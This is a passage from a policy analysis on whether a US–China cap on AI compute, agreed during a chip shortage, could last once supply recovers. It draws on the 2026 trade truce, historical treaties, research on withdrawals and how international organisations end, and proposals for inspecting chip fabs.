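Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Renshaw and Singh (2026) reported in *Trump says Board of Trade has brought 'greater balance' to US-China ties* that Trump praised the new Board of Trade, a joint body the two presidents had agreed in May to create, for bringing "greater balance" to the relationship. The board had held its first official meeting by video six days earlier. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved and that the two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December.

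It is unclear whether the US and Chinese leaders decided what would happen to the truce after January. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to maintain it, but BigGo is a news aggregator and gave no new end date. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reported no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or technology in that day's three-way talks with Russia. In early December the main suspensions were still due to end on 10 January.

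### What a short deadline does

A deadline every few months gives both governments a reason to keep talking. Neither has to trust the other for long, and each can use the next renewal to raise a complaint, as Bessent did over farm purchases. Leaving is also easy, because a suspension expires on the date in the text without either government having to give notice or accuse the other of cheating.

That flexibility leaves businesses with less certainty. The consultancy China Briefing's *Xi-Trump Meeting in Washington* (2026) called the clarity from the extension important but short-lived. American farm groups want a more durable agreement that gives producers greater certainty, according to JC Post's *U.S., China extend trade truce* (2026), a local news report from Kansas. China has promised to buy soybeans until the end of 2028, but the truce that includes this promise could end before farmers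 plant the 2027 crop.

The effect is larger for factories. Two months of guaranteed supplies can justify stockpiling Chinese magnets, but not building a motor factory that will need them for 20 years. The owner of such a factory would rather pay more to a supplier outside China. A short truce therefore encourages companies to invest in substitutes that will make the truce less necessary, though not reliably, because cheap Chinese exports can ruin a new producer while it lasts. The Defense Department dealt with that risk by guaranteeing MP a minimum price for ten years, at almost twice the market price at the time.

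Repeated short extensions of a compute cap would probably have a similar effect. Cloud companies would hesitate to design products around a cap that might soon end, and would instead prepare for it to expire in the ways Finke warns about.

### Why the truce is not a compute cap

The truce limits the measures each government takes against the other's trade. It doesn't limit Chinese chip production or American magnet production, and neither country has to give up a capability to comply.

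If the truce expires, the tariffs and export controls come back and both countries lose supplies they are using, whereas if a compute cap expires, each country can install chips the cap had forbidden. The prospect of losing supplies encourages both countries to renew the truce, but a government that wants more compute may look forward to the end of a cap. It would have a comparable reason to renew the cap only if it feared its rival's progress, or AI itself, more than it wanted its own extra chips.

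Cheating is also easier to notice under the truce than under a limit on AI compute, because a secret training run doesn't interrupt anyone's deliveries. A manufacturer whose magnets don't arrive will complain to its government within weeks, and the government can respond by holding back something of its own.

New factories would also affect a compute cap differently from the truce. A Chinese fab that makes AI chips could supply a breakout from a cap, whereas under the truce it reduces China's dependence on American chips and the United States can still buy as many magnets as before.

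## What separates the limits that lasted from those that lapsed

The truce between the United States and China has lasted little more than a year, so it can't show much by itself. The table compares it with eight older limits. "Recovery" means the return of whatever was scarce or, in Russia's case, the return of its emissions.

| Limit | Cost when agreed | Cost after recovery | If governments do nothing | How one country gets out | Outcome by December 2026 |
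|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's Kyoto target | None | Never tested, because emissions stayed low | Lapses | Refuse a new target, or leave on a year's notice | Russia refused a new target |
| Whaling ban | High for minke whales, lower for fin whales | Rises as stocks grow | Continues | Object in time, or leave | In force, but three countries kept hunting |
| Arctic fishing limit | None | Not yet tested | Continues | Leave on six months' notice | In force |
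| Antarctic mining ban | None | Not yet tested | Continues | Almost no way out before 2053 | In force |
| EU cut in gas demand | Little, because high prices had the same effect | Little | Lapses | Ignore it, since it was voluntary | Lapsed |
| EU gas storage target | High | Lower, until the next shortage | Lapses | Use the exemptions | Renewed once, on looser terms |
| IMC allocations | High for American manufacturers | None, because anyone could buy | Lapses | Ignore the recommendation | Ended as each shortage eased |
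| IEA oil import ceilings | Little | Would have risen with cheap oil | Lapses | Leave on a year's notice | Lapsed |
| US–China truce | Each side holds back some trade weapons | Not yet tested | Lapses | Wait for the deadline | Extended by two months |

Whether a limit continues by default fits the outcomes best. All three limits that do are in force, while four of the six that lapse unless governments renew them have ended. The other two, the gas storage target and the truce, are only weak exceptions, because governments loosened the target when they renewed it and extended the truce by just two months. A bigger problem is that two of the three limits that continue by default haven't been much of a burden to anyone yet. The whaling limit is the only one that continued by default and also became more burdensome to obey, and the countries that most wanted to hunt found ways around it.

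The burden a limit imposes only partly explains whether it lasts. The whaling ban probably lasted partly because few of the governments voting on it had whalers. But the EU's cut in gas demand lapsed even though by then hardly anyone was giving up gas because of it. Even a limit that imposes little burden needs someone who wants to keep it when it comes up for renewal.

A limit may last longer if the reason for it outlasts the shortage, as opposition to whaling did, unlike the case for the IMC's allocations. Fear of AI could also outlast a chip shortage. Kyoto is an exception to this pattern, because climate change was still a danger when Russia, Japan and New Zealand refused new targets.

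### End dates in a larger sample

Nine cases can't settle much, but political scientists have studied hundreds of agreements and organisations. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, describes a random sample of 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004, drawn from the United Nations Treaty Series, the UN's register of treaties. The agreements cover economics, the environment, human rights and security. One set of coders recorded the problem each agreement addressed and another recorded its terms, so that knowing one wouldn't influence how a coder judged the other.

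Most of these agreements have an end date. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's book on the sample, reports one in over 80 percent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones. According to *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016), 70 percent of the agreements let a party withdraw, and 19 percent have an escape clause, which lets a party set aside an obligation without leaving. Only 13 agreements have no end date, no withdrawal clause and no escape clause. A permanent compute cap with neither clause would therefore be very unusual.

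These figures describe the terms governments wrote, so they don't show which limits lasted, but they do suggest why governments choose end dates. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) treats an end date as insurance against events that change what an agreement is worth. The theory predicts more end dates where the future is less certain and governments are more averse to risk, and the sample supports it. The future of AI and chip supply is very uncertain, so negotiators will probably want an end date whether or not it makes the cap more fragile.

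An agreement with an end date can still last. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota, to raise and steady the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African exporters expected to grow. Both groups were willing to sign a short agreement because they could bargain again later. Members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent. Koremenos counts this as about 25 years of successful cooperation through a series of temporary agreements.

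The coffee quotas are good evidence that limits don't have to be permanent to last. But exporters gained money from them directly, because selling less coffee raised the price of what they did sell. The United States, the largest importer, went along because it feared that falling prices would push Latin American countries towards the Soviet side. When that fear passed, the quotas lost their main supporter outside the exporting countries. The parties to a compute cap would gain safety, which is harder to see in a budget than export revenue.

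End dates also seem to speed up negotiations. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay? (2014)* found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate. That may be partly because some subjects that call for permanent rules are also hard to negotiate. Still, if a five-year cap took 18 months to negotiate and a permanent one took three years, talks that began now would produce the permanent text at the end of 2029, after the first large wave of new fabs, and the limit might then bind on the day it took effect.

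### How international organisations end

An agency that monitors a cap could survive even if the cap didn't. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) covers 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 had ceased to exist, at an average age of 23. Successors replaced 61, members dissolved 58, 48 fell into disuse and 40 merged with other bodies. Only four ended because their founding treaties expired, but most organisations never had an expiry date, so the low count doesn't show that such dates are harmless.

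Eilstrup-Sangiovanni then used a Cox model, a statistical method from medical research that estimates how much each feature changes the risk of death at a given age. A coefficient of b multiplies the risk by eᵇ. These results count only organisations that ended without a successor or a merger:

| Feature | Coefficient | Risk multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Each additional member | −0.045 | 0.96 |
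| Technical or scientific work, compared with economic | −0.754 | 0.47 |
| Security work, compared with economic | 0.581 | 1.79 |

On these figures, ten more members would cut the risk by about a third, although effective organisations may attract more members in the first place. A security organisation faces nearly four times the risk that a technical one does. Counting chips is technical work, but a compute agency would do it for security reasons, and its members would argue over what the counts meant for the balance of power. The agency would probably resemble an alliance more than a technical body like the Universal Postal Union, which dates from 1874.

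Young organisations are also more likely to end. In *What kills international organisations?*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020) reports that 55 percent of organisations less than ten years old ended between 1939 and 1949, about twice the rate for all organisations. In the calmer years from 1968 to 1978, 15 percent of young organisations ended. An agency founded during a chip shortage would still be young when supply recovered. New fabs would be a smaller shock than a world war, but they could shift power between the parties, which is one of the changes that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni links to organisations ending.

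The evidence on staff is mixed. The IEA had a permanent secretariat and the IMC had hardly any, which seems to explain much of why the IEA outlasted the IMC. Other researchers have also found that organisations with large secretariats are less likely to die. But Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that central powers to monitor members, settle disputes and enforce rules didn't significantly reduce the death rate of international organisations in the periods she examined most closely.

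Some organisations survive without doing what their founders wanted. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) examined 70 economic organisations meant to promote free trade, using data from 1948 to 2013. Gray used a standard trade model to predict how much each organisation's members would trade, given the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a common language. Gray classed an organisation as a "zombie" if it still met but its members traded less than predicted. About 52 percent of the organisations were alive, 38 percent were zombies and 10 percent were dead.

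The measure is rough because a trade model misses achievements outside trade. The West African organisation ECOWAS, for example, achieved little on trade but became good at peacekeeping. Even so, zombie organisations outnumbered dead ones by nearly four to one, so an agency's survival is weak evidence that its rules still work. A compute agency could keep holding meetings and publishing chip counts while its members granted themselves one exemption after another, much as EU governments did with gas storage.

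### When a country leaves

Governments threaten to leave international organisations far more often than they leave them. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, and find that about 90 percent of threats did not lead to withdrawal. They argue that governments usually use leaving as a way to bargain. In 2018, for example, the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs, and dropped the threat before the notice period ended.

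Countries that are losing power relative to others are more likely to leave an agreement, because their bargaining position is about to get worse. Rising countries have a reason to wait. The United States might therefore threaten to leave a compute agreement if it saw its lead shrinking, while China might prefer to stay and ask for a higher ceiling later. New fabs would make a threat to leave by either country more believable, since that country could then buy the chips it wanted.

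A member's withdrawal rarely destroys an international organisation. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, applied a Cox model to 532 organisations and found no general link between withdrawals and deaths. The exception was withdrawal by a founding member, where the estimate implies about five times the usual risk of death in the following year (coefficient 1.664), with a margin of error from 1.4 to nearly 20 times. Organisations died at a rate of only 0.7 percent a year and the data contain 74 withdrawals by founders, so this result probably depends on two or three deaths.

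They also found that the departure of an economically powerful member was associated with survival, perhaps because it prompts reform or leaves a more united group behind. The evidence is weaker than it looks. The data include 100 such departures, and at a death rate of 0.7 percent a year, fewer than one death would be expected in the year after them. The very large negative coefficient, about −37, suggests there were none, which could easily have happened by chance.

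These findings offer little reassurance about an agreement between two countries. The study covered only organisations with at least three members, and excluded two small ones because a departure could have ended them by definition. A bilateral compute agreement would end if either the United States or China left. Countries that leave organisations come back in 40 to 50 percent of cases, but coming back to a compute agreement would not undo the damage, because a country that rejoined after three years would still have all the chips it had installed in the meantime.

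Japan ended the Washington Naval Treaty's limits for every party. Five powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. It capped Japan's battleships and battlecruisers at 315,000 tons and those of Britain and the United States at 525,000 tons each. Under Article XXIII, the treaty ran until 31 December 1936 and would continue after that unless a party gave two years' notice, which would end it for all five. Japan, which wanted equality, gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. Finke cites the treaty's relative success as a reason to leave a withdrawal clause out of an AI agreement when no outsider could catch up. But the treaty itself gave every party a way out, and Japan used it. The treaty also required the navies to scrap ships from the start, so a limit that binds early can still fail later.

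### Why obeying a slack limit proves little

In 1993 the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments generally try to keep their treaties. They thought failures usually came from vague wording, weak administration or the time needed to make changes, so discussion and practical help should do more good than punishment.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom disputed this in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that compliance is high largely because governments sign treaties that require little of them. They measured a treaty's depth by how much it changes what governments would otherwise have done. Governments gain more from cheating on a deeper treaty, so deterring them takes a stronger punishment.

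The depth of a compute cap signed in a shortage would increase as supply recovered, even if the cap's text stayed the same. In the worked example with a cap of 130 chips, the depth is 0 in the first year, 120 chips in the second and 470 in the third. Penalties that seem adequate at signing may be far too weak two years later, and nobody would have had a chance to test them.

Suppose the United States thinks there is a 50 percent chance that China would keep to the cap once it binds (all the numbers here are invented). While the cap is slack, China complies whatever it intends, so a year of perfect compliance leaves the estimate at 50 percent. Now suppose that the cap binds, that a sincere China would comply with 95 percent probability and that an insincere one would do so with 40 percent, to avoid suspicion. A year of compliance then raises the estimate to:

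0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40) ≈ 70 percent

Some duties, such as admitting inspectors and declaring every data centre, are burdensome even in a shortage. A government that meets them promptly gives better evidence of its intentions than one that stays under a ceiling it can't reach. Chayes and Chayes's work is also most useful here, because the parties could use the shortage years to find ambiguous definitions and honest counting errors, so that they don't mistake them for cheating later.

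Later work suggests that treaties change how governments behave, and don't only attract those that would have behaved well anyway. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that governments that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against certain currency restrictions were less likely to impose them. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that much of the difference came from the kind of government that accepted the rule. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared governments that had been similar before some of them accepted it, and still found an effect. So signing a treaty may restrain a government somewhat, though accepting a currency rule is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead in AI.

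### The ratchet effect

The economist Robert Higgs gave a reason to expect emergency measures to last. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he argued that the American government grew during the world wars and the Depression and shrank afterwards, but stayed larger than it would otherwise have been. This ratchet effect occurs because officials want to keep their new agencies, companies come to depend on the new rules, and the public gets used to both. In 1943, for example, Congress made employers deduct income tax from wages to help pay for the war, and employers still do this. Old powers can also come back into use, as when President Roosevelt closed the banks in 1933 under a law Congress had passed for the First World War.

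Higgs's ratchet concerns governments that gain power over other people and then decide whether to give it up. Under a compute cap, governments would be deciding whether to keep restricting themselves, and dropping the cap would give them more freedom. The ratchet isn't reliable even where governments do gain power, since EU ministers gave up their power to order cuts in gas use within two years of getting it.

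The effect might still occur inside each country. A cap would need offices to license data centres and track chips, and the staff would have the usual reasons to defend those offices. Some AI companies might also defend the cap because it would keep permitted chips scarce and valuable. A company that already had many of them might prefer that to plentiful, cheap chips for its competitors. But it would like an exemption for itself even more, so its support wouldn't be dependable.

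International organisations have a similar ratchet. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni describes a theory that staff who have finished their task look for new ones to justify their jobs. The IEA's move into electricity and battery minerals fits that theory. The move kept the agency going but did not bring back the import ceilings.

### Few cases, and mostly famous ones

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni criticises research on why NATO outlived the Cold War for rarely comparing it with alliances that dissolved. Features that seem to explain NATO's survival may have been just as common among the alliances that failed. The table of nine limits has a similar bias, which probably makes limits look more durable than they are. The whaling ban is famous partly because it has lasted forty years. A sharing scheme that collapsed within months would have left few records, and talks that failed before the shortage ended would have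 left no treaty.

The nine cases also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the two gas rules came from the same governments in the same crisis and four of the limits have not yet been through a recovery. Of the other five, only the whaling ban and the oil import ceilings resemble a chip cap, in that recovery makes the limit more burdensome.

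## Terms that could bind after chip supply recovers

No earlier limit has faced quite the same conditions a chip cap would face, so negotiators would have to adapt terms from several agreements. The size of the cap is the easiest term to change.

### A cap that rises with supply

Suppose the parties in the worked example agreed that their cap of 130 chips would double every year:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
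|---|---|---|---|
| Stock without an agreement | 110 | 250 | 600 |
| Chips forgone under a fixed cap of 130 | 0 | 120 | 470 |
| Cap that doubles every year | 130 | 260 | 520 |
| Chips forgone under the rising cap | 0 | 0 | 80 |

The rising cap doesn't bind until the third year, when the parties give up 13 percent of the chips they could have had, compared with 78 percent under the fixed cap. It also leaves less idle factory capacity that a party planning a breakout could use. Fabs can make 350 chips in the third year. Under the fixed cap, none of them could go into AI data centres except as replacements, so that whole capacity would be available for a breakout. Under the rising cap, the parties could lawfully install 270, leaving spare capacity for only 80.

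The drawback is much weaker restraint. By the third year the parties would own four times as many chips as the fixed cap allows. They would also have less time to respond to a secret breach. If compute doubled every year, the same extension of Gan's formula for equal rivals implies that this time would become too short after about 28 months. A cap that rose by half each year would be a compromise. It would reach 195 chips in the second year, when the parties would forgo 55, and about 292 in the third, when they would forgo 308.

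Fabs under construction are a particular problem because their owners have already spent the money. Negotiators of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, faced a similar problem with unfinished chemical plants. The original text, in the UN Environment Programme's *Article 2*, let some countries add the output of such plants to their baselines. To qualify, a country had to have started building the plants or signed contracts for them before 16 September 1987, the day the treaty opened for signature, and provided for them in national legislation before January 1987. It also had to finish them by the end of 1990 and keep its yearly consumption of the chemicals to half a kilogram per person. A compute agreement could likewise allow for fabs that companies had begun before the talks, without rewarding anyone for starting new fabs during the talks.

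A schedule can set the wrong cap if its forecasts are wrong. If the shortage lasted and the stock reached only 140 in the second year, a cap of 260 would leave a lot of headroom, as Russia's Kyoto target did. The parties could tie the cap to actual chip output instead, but each would then have a reason to raise it by subsidising more fabs. Either way, the cap would rise regardless of progress on safety.

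### Renewal and notice

The older limits that continued by default lasted better than those that needed renewal. The renewal rule also mattered for two nuclear treaties. New START, which capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term that could be extended by no more than five years. Finke recounts that the two governments used the extension, Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which forbids most countries to acquire nuclear weapons, began with a 25-year term, but a majority of its members could extend it for everyone, and in 1995 they made it permanent.

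In an agreement between the United States and China, neither country could outvote the other, so renewal by default would mean only that the cap continued until one of them gave notice.

Arms treaties often make withdrawal easy. The Chemical Weapons Convention has much the same "extraordinary events" clause as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It lets a member withdraw on 90 days' notice, according to the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, and each member judges for itself whether such an event has occurred. A government with new fabs and a rival to worry about could probably claim one soon. Negotiators could specify that growth in chip supply doesn't count, so that a government would at least have to give a different reason in public.

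Negotiators could also ask for a longer notice period before withdrawal, ideally longer than the remaining party would need to respond to a secret breach. But a government that has to wait a year to leave while an outsider catches up may cheat secretly instead, and the others would get no warning.

### Plentiful chips as a legal excuse

A government that didn't want to wait might argue that the agreement no longer bound it because chips had become plentiful. International law has a rule for such arguments. Helfer counts thirteen articles on ending or leaving treaties in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, in *Terminating Treaties* (2012). They apply where negotiators have not written their own terms. The text published by the FCDO (1980), Britain's foreign ministry, includes Article 62, on a "fundamental change of circumstances". A government can use such a change as a ground for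 leaving only if all of these conditions hold:

- The parties did not foresee the change.
- The earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent.
- The change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform.

The United States has never ratified the convention, but the International Court of Justice treats Article 62 as largely a statement of customary law, which also binds countries outside the convention.

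The court applied the rule in 1997, in a dispute about dams on the Danube. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build joint works at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros for electricity, flood control and shipping. Hungary stopped work in 1989 and announced in May 1992 that it was ending the treaty, citing the political upheaval in eastern Europe, the project's falling economic value and new knowledge about environmental damage.

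In *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros Project*, the International Court of Justice rejected the argument and held, by eleven votes to four, that Hungary's notice had no legal effect. The court accepted that the project might have looked less profitable in 1992 than in 1977, but not by enough to radically transform Hungary's obligations. It also did not think that advances in environmental knowledge were completely unforeseen. The treaty also contained articles "designed to accommodate change", which the two countries could have used to adapt the project.

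A recovery in chip supply would be an even weaker excuse. Chipmakers have already published opening dates for their new fabs, and forecasters disagree only about when the shortage will end, so a government that signed in 2026 could not plausibly call the recovery unforeseen. It might have a stronger case on the second condition, since it could say, perhaps truthfully, that it had agreed only because chips were scarce. Negotiators could weaken that claim by writing into the agreement that they expect supply to grow and intend the cap to apply when it does. A procedure for adjusting the cap would also help, because a court could tell a dissatisfied party to use it.

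As for the third condition, going from 0 to 470 forgone chips is a large increase in the burden of the limit. But the duty to stay below 130 would be the same as on the day of signing, and the judges in the Danube case did not accept that lower profits were enough to meet this condition.

Under Article 65 of the convention, a government that wants to leave on such grounds also has to give its reasons and normally wait at least three months for objections, whereas Hungary had allowed six days.

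Winning in court may not achieve much, though. The judges told both sides to negotiate in good faith, yet Hungary never built the dam at Nagymaros. Neither the United States nor China accepts the court's general jurisdiction, so a dispute over chips might never reach it. The rule would mainly affect reputation. A government that withdrew because chips were cheap would struggle to persuade other countries that it had a right to leave.

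### Duties on a country that leaves

North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the NPT, then reversed its decision before the notice period ended. It left in 2003, claiming that only one day of the original notice period remained. A working paper at the NPT Review Conference (2015) proposed stricter terms, under which no declaration could shorten the notice period, the other members would consult whenever one gave notice, and inspectors would draw up a final inventory of everything under their supervision in the departing country.

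A final inventory would suit a compute agreement well, because inspectors would already have most of the figures and the other side would learn how much compute the departing country had. The draft by Scher and colleagues goes much further and would require a departing country to surrender or disable its AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

An agreement could also require a country to meet its current commitment before its withdrawal takes effect. AILAC, a group of Latin American and Caribbean countries, proposed this rule during the Paris climate talks, but the final text requires only a year's notice. Such a rule would have stopped Canada from leaving the Kyoto Protocol 16 days before the end of a period in which it had exceeded its target. In a compute agreement, it would stop a country that had installed too many chips from giving notice and leaving with them.

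Other duties can continue after a country leaves a treaty. Under Article 47 of the Energy Charter Treaty, a former member has to protect existing foreign energy investments for another 20 years. According to the Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*, a government can plead changed circumstances only in exceptional cases. Negotiators have to write any duty that outlasts withdrawal into the treaty, because Article 70 of the Vienna Convention otherwise frees a departing country from further obligations.

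Enforcing these duties would be much harder for chips than for energy investments. An investor can take a government to arbitration and try to seize that government's assets abroad, but no tribunal could make the United States or China hand over a million chips. Governments also have more reason not to sign a treaty that demands more of countries that leave. Requiring them to keep inspectors in place until the last day of the notice period is more realistic because it demands less.

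### Limits that are easier to tighten than to loosen

A cap agreed in a shortage would probably be too high to restrain anyone, but a ratchet clause would let the parties lower it later. The usual model is the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure, which the current version of UNEP's *Article 2* sets out:

1. The parties receive an expert assessment, and the treaty's secretariat circulates any proposal at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
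2. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the proposal by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
3. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after they receive formal notice.

Governments don't have to ratify each adjustment to the Montreal Protocol, so its limits can be tightened quickly. The first adjustments were agreed in London on 29 June 1990 and took effect just over eight months later, on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The Kyoto Protocol's Doha amendment took eight years. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists changes from seven meetings, the latest in 2018.

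The procedure isn't strictly a ratchet, since nothing in the text stops the parties from using the same vote to loosen a limit. In 2018 they widened a narrow exemption, which covers uses such as servicing old fire-suppression equipment. The original treaty came closer to a ratchet because it made a cut the default. Members had to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 1998–99 unless two-thirds of those voting, accounting for two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise.

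Substitutes probably explain most of the willingness to tighten. Electronics companies found they could clean circuit boards with water-based products or skip the cleaning altogether. Large chemical companies sold replacements for the chemicals they were giving up, so a faster phase-out could increase their sales. Farmers had fewer good alternatives to methyl bromide, a pesticide covered by the same treaty. Industrialised countries were due to stop using it by 2005, but the United States obtained exemptions that year for more than a third of its 1991 use. The voting rule was the same for both groups of chemicals, so it can't explain the difference, though it does explain why the cuts governments wanted took effect so quickly.

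The nearest substitute for AI chips is a better training method, which achieves the same result with less compute. It would make a lower cap easier to accept but also less useful, because a dangerous AI system is just as dangerous when a company trains it on fewer chips. By contrast, a refrigerator with a new coolant does the same job without damaging the ozone layer.

The voting rule would also need changing. The protocol originally required the two-thirds majority to represent half of all consumption, but an amendment published by UNEP replaced this requirement with the separate majorities. A vote weighted by compute would favour the United States. Separate majorities in an American-led group and a Chinese-led group would be fairer, but each power could probably block any change.

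With only two parties, an automatic rule might work better. They could agree at signing that whenever the cap was more than 10 percent above the actual stock at the yearly count, it would fall to that level. In the worked example, the cap would drop from 130 to 121 after the first year. Agreeing on this in advance would avoid a quarrel like Ukraine's over its unused Kyoto allowance. But each party would have a reason to buy every chip it could find before the count. They would also be committing to a limit before knowing what they would have to give up, which may be why governments would refuse the clause.

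### Inspecting fabs before they open

New fabs make a cap harder to keep, but they also give governments a chance to improve monitoring. Until a fab opens, its owner needs permits, often public money, and machines from very few suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could make permits, funding and machine sales conditional on inspectors having access from the first day of production. Once the fab is running, its owner needs much less from governments and has customers who would protest at any interruption.

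*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that inspectors could check whether a fab stayed within a chip production limit, made only authorised designs, and built any required controls into the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) adds cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits. According to notes at If Anyone Builds It, phone chips made on the same production lines would be easy to tell from AI chips, because today's AI chips have far more high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

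*How to Catch a GPU* proposes tracking each new chip through testing, packaging and installation in a monitored data centre, and halting production at any fab where inspectors can't do this. It judges that this would work today because so few plants make the necessary parts, and nobody could hide a fab capable of making frontier AI chips. If inspectors track every new chip, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins.

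That first search would still matter. The survey cites an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which Epoch AI could link to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million are 22 percent of the total, though inspectors could probably trace many of them. If the stock grew 5.2-fold, as it would under the rising cap, and inspectors tracked every new chip, the same 4.5 million would be about 4 percent of the total. A country that relied on them for a breakout would then be much further behind everyone else.

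If the parties signed at the end of 2026, they would have only six to nine months to put such terms in place before TSMC's second Arizona fab is due to open. *The Window Before the Workarounds*, an essay published by China Focus (2026), makes a similar case for acting early, arguing that American tariffs on China came too late, after companies had built supply networks flexible enough to route around them. China's share of American imports fell by eight percentage points between 2017 and 2024, while total imports kept growing. The comparison is loose, because a fab is much harder to move than an order for consumer goods such as shoes.

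The United States and its allies would have far less influence over Chinese fabs than over those in Arizona or Taiwan. China pays for its own fabs, and export controls already deny it EUV machines, so they can't threaten to withhold funding or machines. They could offer the machines in return for inspections, but China could then build a stronger chip industry and keep it after leaving the agreement. Scher and Thiergart note that even shared export controls are difficult to protect against a country that later breaks the agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. American officials would be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors into an Arizona fab, where they might learn how TSMC makes its chips.

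### Chip access for members

The cap would restrict members more as supply recovered, but a benefit that grew with supply would offset some of that. For example, only members might be allowed to buy AI chips. That right would be worth little during a shortage, when the chips are sold out anyway, and more as supply recovered. In the worked example with a rising cap, members could add 10 chips in the first year, 140 in the second and 270 in the third, so a country that left in the third year would lose access to far more chips than one that left in the first.

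The threat of exclusion would work best on countries that have no chip industry of their own. The United States can already buy the best chips, and China's dependence on foreign ones should shrink as Huawei expands. The two countries whose departure would matter most would therefore have the least to lose from exclusion. China would have more reason to stay if the agreement also relaxed American export controls, but the United States would then give up some of its lead.

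### Penalties that no single country can veto

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tested automatic penalties. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and other countries lifted sanctions in return. The negotiators knew that Russia or China could veto new sanctions at the UN Security Council, so they included a mechanism known as snapback. If a participant reported serious non-compliance, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so no country alone could stop the sanctions from returning.

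The deal also had several sunset clauses. UN restrictions on Iran's arms trade ended in 2020 and those on missiles in 2023, and the snapback option was due to expire on 18 October 2025. As that date approached, France, Germany and Britain had to choose between restoring the sanctions and losing the power to do so. They used snapback, and the sanctions returned on 27 September and were still in force a year later, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

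Russia and China couldn't stop the UN sanctions on Iran from returning, but they could obstruct enforcement. In September 2026 they opposed an attempt to revive the committee that oversees the sanctions, according to *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026). A week later they vetoed a resolution to extend the mandate of the expert panel meant to monitor compliance, though 11 of the Security Council's 15 members supported it. The council had never approved any members for the panel. Russia maintained that the whole arrangement had expired in October 2025, while France replied that the sanctions had legally returned before that date, as *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported.

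The sanctions on Iran returned by default, but the panel needed a vote, and that vote failed. A compute agreement with automatic penalties would therefore need a standing inspection body and budget that also continued by default. Even then, penalties might not restore compliance. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, before the sanctions returned, and more than a year after the bombing UN inspectors still couldn't verify what had happened to Iran's enriched uranium.

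Snapback would also work differently between equals. In the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, several powerful countries threatened a weaker one with sanctions they had used before. The United States and China would each have to penalise the other, perhaps through export licences that expired every six months unless both governments confirmed that the cap was holding. Either government could then impose the penalty by refusing to confirm, even without good evidence, and the other could not veto it. To prevent that, they could let independent inspectors decide whether a breach had occurred, but each would then have to accept a finding against itself.

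### Powerful countries can leave anyway

Sceptics can reply that this drafting matters little because great powers leave treaties when the stakes are high enough, whatever the text requires. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and Russia stopped taking part in New START while it was still in force. If the main penalty for breaking an AI agreement is a loss of reputation, as Finke assumes, a government that expected AI to decide the balance of power for decades might consider that a minor loss.

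But terms can affect when a country leaves and what it loses by leaving. President Trump's first-term withdrawals from the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement show how much the timing can differ. The Iran deal had no notice period, and Trump began restoring sanctions the day he announced the American exit in May 2018. The Paris Agreement barred members from giving notice during its first three years and required them to wait another year after giving it. Trump announced that exit in June 2017, but it took effect only in November 2020, the day after the presidential election. His successor rejoined within months. When Trump left again in his second term, the three-year bar had passed and he had to wait only a year.

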